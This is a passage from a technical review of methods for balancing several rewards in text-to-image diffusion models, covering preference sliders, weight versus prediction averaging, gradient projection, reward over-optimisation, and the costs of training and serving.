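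Their evaluation uses four pairs of metrics, each combining a photorealism score with a sketch score. The photorealism score comes from either CLIP or Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can rate an image on request. The sketch score comes from either CLIP or SigLIP, which, like CLIP, matches images with text. The table gives the hypervolumes, with the photorealism metric named first.

| Method | Qwen and SigLIP | CLIP and CLIP | Qwen and CLIP | CLIP and SigLIP |
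|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.247 | 0.0014 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Rewritten prompts | 0.145 | 0.0006 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Weight averaging | 0.109 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Retrained for each weight | 0.085 | 0.0006 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

ParetoSlider leads on every pair by a factor of at least 1.7. The paper ranks the retrained models last on all four pairs, but given the margins of error, they are level with weight averaging or slightly ahead of it on two. They are clearly last only on the first pair.

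Rewritten prompts score higher than weight averaging on all four pairs, but only slightly on three of them. Adding a few words to the prompt therefore works at least as well for choosing between a photograph and a sketch as training two specialist models and averaging their weights. It may not work as well for choosing between fidelity and beauty, which is harder to put into words. Rewritten prompts also scored higher than ParetoSlider on two general quality metrics, aesthetics (0.594 against 0.568) and CLIPScore (0.278 against 0.254).

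It is unclear how independent some of these metrics are of the training rewards, because one appendix describes the sketch reward as a SigLIP classifier and another as a Qwen score. If it was SigLIP, two of the pairs include the training reward. If it was Qwen, the photorealism score in two pairs comes from the same network, given a different question. Only the pair that uses CLIP for both scores avoids both problems, and ParetoSlider also leads on that pair.

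A second experiment compared ParetoSlider, weight averaging and prediction averaging at 21 settings. The two averaging methods used the same two specialists. The table shows some of these settings, with Qwen's photorealism scores for all three methods followed by CLIP's sketch scores.

| Weight on sketch | Photorealism: ParetoSlider | Photorealism: weight averaging | Photorealism: prediction averaging | Sketch: ParetoSlider | Sketch: weight averaging | Sketch: prediction averaging |
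|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
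| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

ParetoSlider reaches the best trade-offs between photorealism and sketch over nearly the whole range. With a weight of 0.55 on the sketch reward, it scores 0.38 on photorealism and 0.18 on sketch. At the same sketch score, weight averaging scores only 0.25 on photorealism. The model fine-tuned only for photorealism still does slightly better at the photorealism end of the range.

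All three sliders keep the settings almost perfectly in order, but none spreads the change evenly. Weight averaging makes 74% of its change in photorealism between settings 0.25 and 0.45. ParetoSlider changes very little up to 0.45, then makes about 65% of its change between 0.45 and 0.65. Prediction averaging is the smoothest. Its largest visible jump is 0.05 on LPIPS, compared with 0.18 for ParetoSlider and 0.25 for weight averaging. A developer could relabel the settings to make any of these sliders feel more even without changing the front.

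### Where weight averaging beats prediction averaging

On the sketch side of the slider, weight averaging does better than prediction averaging, the reverse of what Cheng and colleagues found. At a sketch weight of 0.40, weight averaging scores 0.25 on photorealism and 0.18 on sketch. Prediction averaging reaches the same photorealism score at a sketch weight of 0.50, but scores only 0.16 on sketch. In this experiment, prediction averaging is the method that falls below the straight line between the specialists. At a sketch weight of 0.60, it scores 0.17 on photorealism and 0.16 on sketch, while the line passes through about 0.17 and 0.18.

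On the photorealistic side, the two methods rank in the same order as before. At 0.35, prediction averaging scores 0.45 and 0.16, and weight averaging scores 0.37 and 0.16. The two fronts cross, so neither method is better for every user.

The number of settings can then determine which method appears to win. The following hypervolumes are computed from all the rounded scores. The reference point is the worst value on each metric, and the area is rescaled so that a model with the best value on both metrics would score 1.

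| Method | Five settings | 21 settings |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Prediction averaging | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Weight averaging | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Retrained for each weight | 0.07 | |

Prediction averaging is ahead with five settings, but with 21 the two methods are practically tied, since the difference of 0.03 could come from rounding. Weight averaging's scores change so quickly between 0.25 and 0.50 that a sweep in steps of 0.25 misses its best compromises. A developer who compares methods at a few settings should add more wherever the scores jump.

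### What could explain the disagreement

The retrained models' low scores are probably weak evidence about retraining in general. At a sketch weight of 0.25, the retrained model already scores 0.12 on photorealism and 0.18 on sketch, close to the pure sketch specialist, and at 0.50 it scores 0.10 and 0.19. Adding raw rewards would produce this result if the sketch reward varied much more between images than the other reward, because the sketch reward's effective weight would then be far above 0.25. Golan and colleagues trained these models on a fixed weighted sum, while Cheng and colleagues rescaled VILA before adding it to ImageReward. The spreads of the two rewards in the sketch experiment would confirm this explanation, but Golan and colleagues don't report them.

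In the image-editing test by Golan and colleagues, the retrained models had a hypervolume of 0.167, against 0.169 for ParetoSlider, with a standard error of about 0.02 for each. Retraining can therefore match a preference-conditioned model on some pairs of rewards.

The partial reversal between weight averaging and prediction averaging is harder to explain because the two studies differ in almost every way. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a diffusion model, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a flow-matching model with a different kind of network. Model size alone seems unlikely to be the cause, since prediction averaging also did better on SDXL, although that test used a single prompt.

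The training methods differ too. The derivation of prediction averaging assumes that each specialist has reached its tilted target, and the approximation's error grows when the KL penalty is weak. Cheng and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1, and Golan and colleagues used 0.0001. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the second multiplies a squared difference between the networks' outputs. A very weak penalty could still have let the specialists move beyond the range in which the approximation works.

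Another possible explanation is the kind of reward. An image can be both faithful and beautiful, but it is hard for one to be both a photograph and a pencil sketch. Prediction averaging overrates noisy images that could still become either one. However, prediction averaging also beat weight averaging when Cheng and colleagues paired two strongly opposed rewards, so opposition between rewards can't be the whole explanation.

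Finally, one study scored images on the training rewards and the other on held-out metrics. Prediction averaging may raise scores on the training rewards without raising scores on other metrics. Scoring both sets of images with both kinds of metric would test this without more training. Separating the other causes would require new specialists, for example ones tuned for fidelity and beauty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the training method from the sketch experiment.

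In each of the three studies, the researchers' own method came first or close to it, and they had to set up the competing methods themselves. No metric can correct for this. None of the three compares a sampler, prediction averaging and a preference-conditioned model on the same task.

None of them reports ratings by people either. The human comparisons in the work on Pareto-guided optimal transport used models with a fixed trade-off, so they can't show whether users notice or like the effect of moving a slider. Maerten and colleagues found that automatic scores track individual people's ratings only loosely, which makes them a weak substitute. A direct test would show people images generated from the same prompt at several settings and ask them to pick the one that best fits a stated preference, such as the club manager's.

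## Finding interference between rewards

Interference is a loss on one reward caused by pursuing another. Some of it is unavoidable. For example, a poster with three lamps, a double bass and a date has less room for atmosphere. The rest comes from the method that combines the rewards.

A comparison can show whether the loss comes from the rewards or from the method. If another method scores higher on both rewards with the same base model and prompts, the first method caused the loss. In the GenEval test by Cheng and colleagues, for example, reward guidance raised VILA but lowered ImageReward, while prediction averaging did better on both, so the drop in ImageReward was avoidable. The other method can be as simple as the coin toss between specialists that beat weight averaging.

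The comparison can't prove that two rewards really conflict, because every method tried so far may share a weakness. A point that scores higher on both rewards counts as better only if it also does better on held-out metrics, since over-optimisation can raise both scores at once.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* uses "conflict" only for trade-offs near the Pareto front. Farther from the front, several rewards can rise together. As an example, the paper tracks its four rewards while training a model only on the CLIP reward.

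| Change from the original model | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +3.4% | +6.6% | +7.3% |
| ICT | +0.3% | +4.5% | +6.2% |
| HPS | −0.1% | −2.6% | −2.8% |
| HP | −0.1% | −1.0% | −4.4% |

The first 3.4% gain in CLIP came with almost no loss of HP, while the last 0.7 points came with a 3.4-point fall in HP. The paper presents this as evidence of intrinsic conflict between the rewards. That may be right for the later steps, but in another of its experiments, tuning a model only on HP raised average CLIP by 4.9% and HP by 0.3%. The two experiments have different starting scores, so they are only roughly comparable, but a moderate gain in CLIP doesn't seem to require any loss of HP.

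### When gradients pull apart

In reward guidance, interference can appear within a single denoising step. Take two gradients of length 1, as in the guidance baseline of Cheng and colleagues, with an angle θ between them. The sampler moves along their weighted average, and for a small step the progress on each reward is

```
progress on r1  =  w1 + w2 · cos θ
progress on r2  =  w2 + w1 · cos θ
```

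With equal weights and gradients at right angles, each reward gains 0.5 per unit of step size. At 120 degrees the cosine is −0.5, and each gains only 0.25. Part of this loss comes from a shorter step, because the gradients partly cancel and their weighted average shrinks from length 0.71 to 0.5. A developer can make up for that part with a larger step size, but the result moves further from the base model.

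Unequal weights can make a reward fall instead of rising slowly. With the club manager's 80:20 weights, the same 120-degree angle yields 0.7 on fidelity and −0.2 on beauty. At this angle, any reward with less than a third of the weight falls.

Gradient projection is a remedy from multi-task learning, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020 under the name gradient surgery. When two gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, the program removes from each one the part that runs against the other:

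```
g1'  =  g1  −  ( g1·g2 / ‖g2‖² ) · g2
```

and likewise for g2. It then combines the two corrected gradients. At 120 degrees the results are as follows.

| Weights on fidelity and beauty | Plain average: fidelity, beauty | After projection: fidelity, beauty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.70, −0.20 | 0.60, 0.15 |

With equal weights, projection only makes the step 1.5 times as long, which a larger step size would also do. With the manager's weights, it changes the step's direction so that beauty no longer falls. But the corrected step equals 0.9 times the fidelity gradient plus 0.6 times the beauty gradient, which changes the manager's 80:20 weighting to 60:40. Someone who would gladly give up beauty for an exact poster doesn't want beauty protected in this way.

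Projection has other limits. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, it removes both and the sampler stops following either reward, whatever the weights. With three rewards, correcting the first reward's gradient against the second's can bring back a conflict with the third. In guidance, the gradients come from a blurry prediction of the finished picture, so the angle between them may be wrong. Two rewards can conflict on a half-formed poster even though some finished poster would satisfy both.

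There is little practical evidence on these methods. Rame and colleagues write that such methods succeed in Atari games but that their own attempts to apply gradient surgery failed. They give no details, and they were training models rather than guiding a sampler, so their failure is only a reason to test projection before relying on it.

### How averaged updates overwrite one another

Weight averaging can cancel or shrink a specialist's changes. If fine-tuning raised a parameter by 0.4 in the fidelity specialist and lowered it by 0.4 in the beauty specialist, an even average cancels both changes. If the parameter didn't change in the beauty specialist, the average keeps half of the fidelity specialist's change. With four specialists, it would keep only a quarter if the parameter didn't change in the other three.

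Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a standard bound on the damage. For an even average of two models, the loss (an error measure, so lower is better) exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most

```
( L / 8 ) · ‖ θ1 − θ2 ‖²
```

where L measures how sharply the loss curves. Specialists twice as far apart can lose four times as much.

*Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (Jeong, Lee and Yoon, 2026) splits each LoRA adapter into its separate directions of change and finds that adapters for different tasks share few of them. Averaging whole adapters gives every direction within an adapter the same weight, so merging can't keep the useful directions and drop the rest. Tasks are also much more sensitive to some directions than to others, so updates of the same size can have very different effects. When the researchers merged eight image classifiers,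 adding the scaled updates kept 64% of the individual classifiers' accuracy on average, while their method, which learns a weight for each direction, kept 76%. They didn't test image generators.

*Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) tried to stop adapters for image generators from interfering by making their updates perpendicular, and concluded that this plays a limited role. Direct merging scored higher than merging with perpendicular updates on all five of the paper's measures of image quality.

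The same paper points out that, within one layer, adding the adapters' weights is equivalent to adding their outputs. The difference between weight averaging and prediction averaging therefore lies in what passes between layers. In a weight-averaged model, each layer passes on a blended signal that no specialist received in training. Prediction averaging runs each specialist separately through all its layers and blends only the final outputs.

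### More than two rewards

If averaging dilutes each specialist, the dilution should get worse as more rewards are added. Cheng and colleagues tested this with equal weights on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They started with ImageReward and VILA, then added JPEG compressibility, which rewards small files, and finally PickScore. The table gives the gain over the untuned model, averaged over the rewards in use.

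| Rewards combined | Prediction averaging | One random specialist per step | Weight averaging | Prediction averaging relative to weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 6.4 times |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 8.2 times |

The ratio grows because weight averaging's gain shrinks toward zero, which also makes the ratio unstable. In the main comparison, which used the same kind of specialists, the ratio for two rewards was 4.2.

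Adding rewards weakens prediction averaging more than its mean gain shows. Compressibility is easy to improve, and its gain of 0.75 in the three-reward test raises the mean. Counting only ImageReward and VILA, prediction averaging's gain fell from 0.46 to 0.30 when compressibility was added, and was 0.31 with all four rewards. Weight averaging's gain on the same two rewards fell from 0.14 to 0.04 and stayed at 0.04 with all four. A developer who adds a reward should therefore check each existing reward separately.

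A second test used ImageReward, VILA and PickScore at several different weightings, on 25 prompts with 30 images each. Cheng and colleagues report that, at every weighting, prediction averaging improved all three rewards more than the baselines did, but they show the results only as a bar chart. These rewards also overlap more than a set that includes file size, so this is a mild test.

### Two rewards that really are opposed

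JPEG compression works best on smooth pictures with little detail, while VILA gives higher scores to fine detail. Cheng and colleagues chose this pair as a hard case. The compressibility specialist scored 1.52 on its own reward and −0.40 on VILA. The methods reached these scores at equal weights.

| Method | Compressibility | VILA | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction averaging | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
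| Weight averaging | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| CoDe | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The comparison omits reward guidance because file size has no usable gradient. Prediction averaging scores better than both other methods on both rewards. Even though the two goals are very different, most of the other methods' losses therefore come from how they combine the rewards rather than from conflict between the rewards.

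How much the two rewards still conflict depends on the untuned model's VILA score, which the paper reports inconsistently. The text gives 0.48, but the main comparison gives −0.14. The VILA specialist scores 0.47, so the 0.48 probably belongs to that specialist. If −0.14 is right, prediction averaging improved both of the "opposed" rewards over the untuned model. They would then conflict only closer to the extremes, where the compressibility specialist gives up some of its VILA score for its last gains in compressibility.

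### Do models tuned by reinforcement learning merge better?

A result from language models seems to contradict these poor scores for weight averaging. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained specialist models for mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking. One set learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and another from rewards for its own answers (reinforcement learning). They then merged the specialists in pairs and measured how much of its original performance each one lost.

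| Merging method | Average loss, supervised | Average loss, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 22% | 17% |
| TIES | 19% | 7% |

TIES discards the smallest changes, uses the specialists' remaining changes to choose whether each parameter should go up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction. It helped the reinforcement-learning models much more than the supervised ones. With plain averaging, the reinforcement-learning models had a modest advantage, and the puzzle specialist still lost 56% of its score.

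One explanation is that reinforcement learning moves the parameters less than supervised training does. For mathematics, the size of the update was 0.78, against 6.5. If the distance between specialists shrinks in proportion, the bound above shrinks by a factor of about 70, far more than the actual improvement under plain averaging. The direction of the change also matters, since Ren and colleagues found that random changes of the same size hardly hurt either kind of model, but moving a supervised model toward the other task's update hurt it.

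This may not carry over to images. Mathematics and coding questions are different inputs, so a merged model can partly keep the two skills apart, whereas fidelity and beauty apply to the same poster. Ren and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning stops changing the model once its answers are good enough, because the advantages shrink toward zero. That makes sense for tasks with right answers, but when a continuous beauty score is standardised within each group, the advantages stay about as large however similar the images become.

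No one seems to have made this comparison for image generators by training the same specialists with both reinforcement learning and supervised training, then merging them. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and their averaged models did worse than chance. Rame and colleagues trained on a fixed set of reward-weighted images, which is closer to supervised training, and their averaged models scored above the straight line between the specialists' scores. The two studies also used different base models and rewards, so the training method may not explain the different results.

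The most favourable image result comes from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. An AI judge compared fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev models with the base model on 1,000 prompts. Two models tuned by reinforcement learning won 64.2% and 63.5% of the comparisons, and a model made by averaging their weights equally won 66.0%. With PickScore as the preference reward, the win rates were 58.1%, 57.1% and 62.6%. The two models often failed on different prompts. One clearly lost to the base model on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but only 92 of these were the same. However, the two models shared most of their rewards and differed mainly in whether training penalised known exploits, and each configuration was trained only once. So adapters tuned by reinforcement learning can merge well when their goals are close, but this experiment did not test merging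 an adapter tuned for fidelity with one tuned for beauty.

### Over-optimisation in a combined reward

Adding a reward can cause interference, but it can also prevent over-optimisation. In the FLUX.2 experiments, the model tuned on the preference reward alone won 50.7% of comparisons with the base model, the one tuned on prompt faithfulness alone won 36.6%, and the one tuned on both won 58.9%. Training on preference alone made images drift toward generic decoration, and training on faithfulness alone washed out detail, so each reward limited over-optimisation of the other.

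A third reward, which penalized unrequested additions, helped more when the program applied it only to prompts that called for strict adherence. This raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2%. When the program applied it to every prompt, the reward also removed harmless background detail and in one case left a flat white field.

The effect of a safeguard also depends on how it enters the total reward. The developers built detectors for two exploits, garbled text and unwanted photorealism. When they added the detectors' verdicts as another reward, the model won 52.6% of comparisons. It won 63.5% when a detected exploit instead cancelled any positive preference reward and avoiding the exploit earned nothing, which left the model no new score to maximize. This veto did better than the added reward, but no better than using no detectors (64.2%).

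Combining models after fine-tuning offers less protection, because the combination inherits each specialist's faults. Suppose again that images are single numbers. A healthy specialist draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while an over-optimised one has lost its diversity and draws from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. At equal weights, the exact product of the two has a mean of 1.98, and an ordinary sampler that averages their predictions gives a mean of about 1.82. The collapsed specialist has nearly all the influence despite its equal weight, and the combined samples vary almost as little as its own.

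A badly specified reward does the same kind of harm at every weight above zero. If the beauty reward gives an undeserved bonus of 0.5 for golden haze and alpha is 0.1, the tilted target makes hazy posters 2.7 times as likely at the manager's beauty weight of 0.2 and 55 times as likely at the hallway buyer's 0.8. The Pareto front won't reveal the problem, because the beauty score includes the bonus. Rame and colleagues suggest that weight averaging could soften the effect of some badly shaped rewards, which is plausible if averaging dilutes a specialist's faults along with its strengths.

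Average scores can hide such damage. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* therefore measures the share of images that beat the base model's on every reward (the joint domination rate) and the share that lose on every reward (the joint collapse rate). Tuning on ICT alone lowered only one of the four average training rewards, HP, by 0.2%. Yet 10.2% of the tuned model's images were worse than the base model's on all four, compared with 2.4% for the paper's own method.

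### Do sampling-time methods suffer less?

Researchers who steer the sampler often argue that steering over-optimises less than fine-tuning does. They have good reason to believe this about simple selection, because keeping the best of eight independent images can make any given image at most eight times as likely as under the base model, however much the reward favours it. But five rounds of choosing among eight continuations raise that limit to a factor of 8⁵, or 32,768, and gradient guidance has no such limit.

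The experiments are consistent with this: tempering protected DAS, and plain guidance erased the welder. *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026), which trains a schedule for guidance strength at each step, also found over-optimisation on some tasks, typically with 100 sampling steps and not with 25. As in fine-tuning, the remedies are stopping early when a held-out reward declines or penalising strong guidance.

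How strongly a method optimises a reward therefore seems to matter more than whether it does so during sampling or training. Guidance during sampling is easier to correct, though, because a developer can weaken it for the next image without retraining, while an over-optimised specialist affects every image until someone replaces it.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
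|---|---|---|---|
| One reward falls as another rises | Real conflict or a fault in the method | Look for another method that is better on both, including on held-out metrics | If one exists, switch to it; otherwise let the user choose the trade-off |
| Guidance barely improves either reward | Opposed gradients | Measure the angle between the gradients at each step | Choose among candidates instead, or try projection |
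| An averaged model does worse than a coin toss between specialists | Updates cancel or dilute each other | Run prediction averaging with the same specialists | Keep prediction averaging, or test TIES and shorter training |
| Gains shrink as rewards are added | Dilution, or one easy reward hiding losses on others | Track every reward separately | Drop overlapping rewards or average predictions |
| Particle sampling returns near-copies | A few particles hold most of the weight | Compute the effective sample size | Raise alpha or add tempering |
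| A jointly trained model jumps to one style at equal weights | The program adds raw rewards before standardising | Compare the rewards' spreads within each prompt | Standardise each reward separately |
| Rewards rise while images get worse | Over-optimisation | Use held-out metrics and the joint collapse rate, and look at the images | Stop earlier, strengthen the KL penalty or veto known exploits |
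| The same flaw appears at almost every weighting | One collapsed specialist or badly specified reward | Sample each specialist alone, then set its weight to zero | Replace the reward or go back to an earlier version of the specialist |

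## What a new trade-off or a new reward costs

Replacing a faulty reward takes little work with some methods and a lot with others. The same is true when a user moves the slider, as the hallway buyer does after deciding that the missing lamp matters after all. It is also true when the developer adds a reward, such as one for legible text because the date on the club manager's posters keeps coming out garbled.

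### Counting the training runs

Suppose the preference weights move in steps of 0.1. The number of possible settings for m rewards is the number of ways to divide ten tenths among them:

```
(m + 9)!  /  ( 10! · (m − 1)! )
```

This gives 11 settings for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four. Retraining needs a separate training run for each setting. Averaging needs one run per reward, a preference-conditioned model needs one run in total, and sampling-time methods need none. The table starts with three rewards.

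| Method | Runs at the start | User moves the slider | Developer adds a fourth reward | Developer corrects one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for each setting | 66 | 0 on the grid, 1 off it | 220 | 55 |
| Weight or prediction averaging | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference-conditioned model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling-time methods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A few of these runs are unnecessary because models that give the affected reward no weight remain valid. A coarser grid also reduces the number of runs. With steps of 0.25, four rewards have only 35 settings. But Rame and colleagues warn that a small change in preferences can call for a very different model, so a coarse grid may leave some users with a poorly suited one.

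### Hours of training

Golan and colleagues report training times for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on six A100 graphics cards. One epoch with fixed weights took 17.3 minutes. Conditioning the model on the weights added 0.7 minutes for two rewards and 1.3 minutes for three. Their main comparison used 12 epochs per model, which gives these totals:

```
one conditioned model         12 · 18.0 min       =   3.6 hours
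two specialists               2 · 12 · 17.3 min   =   6.9 hours
five fixed-weight models      5 · 12 · 17.3 min   =  17.3 hours
```

All of these models also needed a six-epoch warm start, which the developers could run once for all of them. At the same speed, the 66 models for three rewards would take about 9.5 days and the 286 models for four rewards about 41 days. The runs are independent, so they could finish sooner on more graphics cards, but the total computation would be the same.

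The conditioned model's advantage depends on 12 epochs being enough to learn a range of trade-offs that grows with each added reward. The timings measure only how long an epoch takes, not how many epochs a model with more rewards needs.

Training time also depends on the algorithm. Golan and colleagues chose DiffusionNFT partly because its developers reported that it was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. At that ratio, a fixed-weight run that takes 3.5 hours with DiffusionNFT would take between 10 and 87 hours with Flow-GRPO.

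### Seconds per image

The sampler's computation has to be repeated for every image, whereas training is done once. Cheng and colleagues timed the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two rewards.

| Method | Seconds per image | Relative to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.46 | 1 |
| Weight averaging | 5.46 | 1 |
| One random specialist per step | 5.64 | 1.03 |
| Prediction averaging | 11.11 | 2.0 |
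| Reward guidance | 121.58 | 22 |
| CoDe | 185.26 | 34 |

A model retrained for one setting also takes 5.46 seconds. The test didn't include ParetoSlider, but it should run at nearly the base model's speed because it adds less than 0.5% to the parameter count.

CoDe's time depends on its settings, which were 20 candidates and five look-ahead steps. Denoising 20 candidates takes about 20 times as long as denoising one image, or 109 seconds. The other 76 seconds presumably go mostly to decoding and scoring the predicted images. If the total time is proportional to the number of candidates, using 4 instead of 20 would cut it to about 37 seconds, but the rewards would probably fall too.

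These times determine whether a slider feels interactive. Generating an image at each of the 11 settings for two rewards, one after another, would take one minute with weight averaging, two minutes with prediction averaging and 34 minutes with CoDe. Adding a third specialist would raise the time for prediction averaging to about 17 seconds per image, while drawing one specialist at random would still take about 5.6 seconds.

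A slow sampler such as CoDe can still take less total time than training specialists when few images are needed, for example by a shop that prints a few hundred posters. Cheng and colleagues needed about 96,000 generated images to train a model on their small prompt set. At 5.46 seconds each, generating the images for two specialists would take 291 hours. Prediction averaging saves 174 seconds per image compared with CoDe, so it would make up for those hours after about 6,000 images, which a public service could easily exceed. The 6,000 figure is rough because updating the models takes extra time and generating images in batches may save some.

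### Serving users with different weights

With weight averaging, each user's preferences lead to different parameters, so the program has to build the right model before it can start an image. *SwiftDiffusion* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured how long similar operations take on SDXL, which on its own takes 2.9 seconds to generate an image. Fetching two LoRA adapters from a remote cache took more than a second. Attaching one adapter of 341 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes) took two seconds with standard software, which wraps each affected layer in a new one designed for training. Adding the update directly to the model's parameters avoids most of that delay.

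Newer work on image services still describes adapters as a source of delay. *ServerlessT2I* (2026) notes the overhead of loading them on demand, and *LegoDiffusion* (2026) adds that they make it harder for different requests to share one copy of a model. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of different adapters in use. Li and colleagues studied 20 days of requests to two retail services and found that users requested more than 14,000 different adapters, far too many to keep in a graphics card's memory.

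A reward slider needs only one adapter per reward. Four adapters of 341 MiB each take up 1.4 gigabytes, so they can all stay in memory. Training a separate adapter for each of the 286 settings would require 102 gigabytes to hold them all, more than fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU. ParetoSlider needs a single adapter and its small added networks, however many settings users choose.

Users with different weights can even share a batch, the group of images that a graphics card processes together. A preference-conditioned model simply receives different weights for each image, and prediction averaging can mix the specialists' outputs separately for each image. Weight averaging can do the same if the program keeps the adapters separate and computes each layer as

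```
output  =  W·x  +  c1·B1·(A1·x)  +  c2·B2·(A2·x)
```

Here x is the layer's input, and only the coefficients c1 and c2 differ between users. This gives exactly the same result as the weight-averaged model but takes a little more computation. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) describes more general systems, such as Punica, that batch requests for entirely different adapters.

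But sharing a batch may not save much time. Li and colleagues found that doubling the batch size for SDXL roughly doubled the time on all three types of graphics card they tested, because a single image already kept the card busy. The main benefit of keeping the adapters separate is that the program doesn't have to rebuild the model for each user.

Li and colleagues also avoid waiting for an adapter to load by starting the image with the base model and attaching the adapter some steps later. This worked for style adapters, which had almost no effect in the early steps. It might work for a beauty specialist, but a fidelity specialist attached late could miss the steps that determine how many lamps hang over the double bass.

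Running the predictions with and without the prompt on separate graphics cards made sampling from the base model 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. A developer could also run the specialists in prediction averaging on separate cards, because they don't depend on one another within a step. Users would wait less, but the total computation would stay the same.

Sampling-time methods instead need access to the rewards whenever they generate an image. The reward models take up memory, and a reward from an outside service adds a delay and possibly a fee to each query. A single image can need thousands of queries. If the service closes, the sampler loses that reward, but a specialist model already fine-tuned on it keeps working.

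### Adding a reward

With any of these methods, the developer first has to put the new reward on the same scale as the others. A sampler can then use it immediately, though alpha may need retuning. The sampler has to compute one more score for each candidate, or one more gradient at each guidance step.

With averaging, the developer trains one specialist for legible text from the same base model, without retraining the others. Users who give the new reward no weight get the same model as before. Rame and colleagues averaged one to five image-captioning specialists, each tuned on a different measure of caption quality. Each additional specialist widened the range of measures on which the averaged model did well. Image generators may benefit less, since weight averaging lost most of its gains as Cheng and colleagues added rewards.

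A preference-conditioned model has no input for a new reward's weight and hasn't been trained to use one, so the straightforward solution is to retrain it on all the rewards. At the speeds above, 12 epochs with three rewards would take 3.7 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for one new specialist. Checking the result may be the larger burden, because retraining can change the images at every setting, including those that existing users like.

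### Extending a preference-conditioned model

One way to avoid starting again is to give the trained model another input and continue training. Part of ParetoSlider's network encodes each weight w as sin(πw) and cos(πw). For a weight of zero these are 0 and 1, so the new input would affect the images even for users who don't want the new reward. If all the network's new connections are set to zero at first, the extended model starts out identical to the old one for those users. Further training should also include the old combinations of weights, or the model may forget them. Golan and colleagues don't test such an extension.

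Another option is to leave the conditioned model unchanged and combine it with a new specialist through prediction averaging. If w3 is the weight of the new reward, the combined prediction is

```
(1 − w3) · conditioned model at weights w1/(1 − w3) and w2/(1 − w3)
   +  w3 · new specialist
```

Suppose the manager gives legible text a weight of 0.3 and divides the rest between fidelity and beauty as before, so that fidelity gets 0.56 and beauty 0.14. The conditioned model still receives 0.8 and 0.2, and its prediction counts for 70% of the average. If both models match their tilted targets and use the same alpha, the correspondingly weighted product of their distributions is exactly the target for all three rewards. The sampler still has the usual errors of prediction averaging, and each image takes about twice as long to generate. This combination is also untested.

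Chen and colleagues offer a third possibility, reward-aware token embeddings. They first train a specialist, then learn a single artificial word that, when added to the prompt, makes the frozen base model imitate the specialist. Training these words takes about 16% as much compute as their repeated-averaging method, but the specialists have to exist first. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each word had a much weaker effect than its specialist.

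| Reward | Base model | With the learned word | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested objects (GenEval) | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Human preference (PickScore) | 21.78 | 22.05 | 23.36 |
| Legible text | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

The word for legible text produced only about a fifteenth of its specialist's gain, so it would do little for the date on the poster. The words also give little control over how strong their effect is. Adding ten copies of a word gave about the same score as adding two, and when a prompt contained several different words, the first accounted for most of the gain.

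Adding the words to a model that had already gone through repeated averaging raised its GenEval score from 0.90 to 0.92 and its text score from 0.92 to 0.94. This suggests that the words can improve a model that has already been tuned, although here they covered the same rewards as the earlier tuning.

The words were much less stable on FLUX.1-dev. Chen and colleagues attribute this to FLUX processing text and image together, so that changing a word can disturb both. But Golan and colleagues say Stable Diffusion 3.5 also processes them together, so there may be another cause.

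### Correcting a reward

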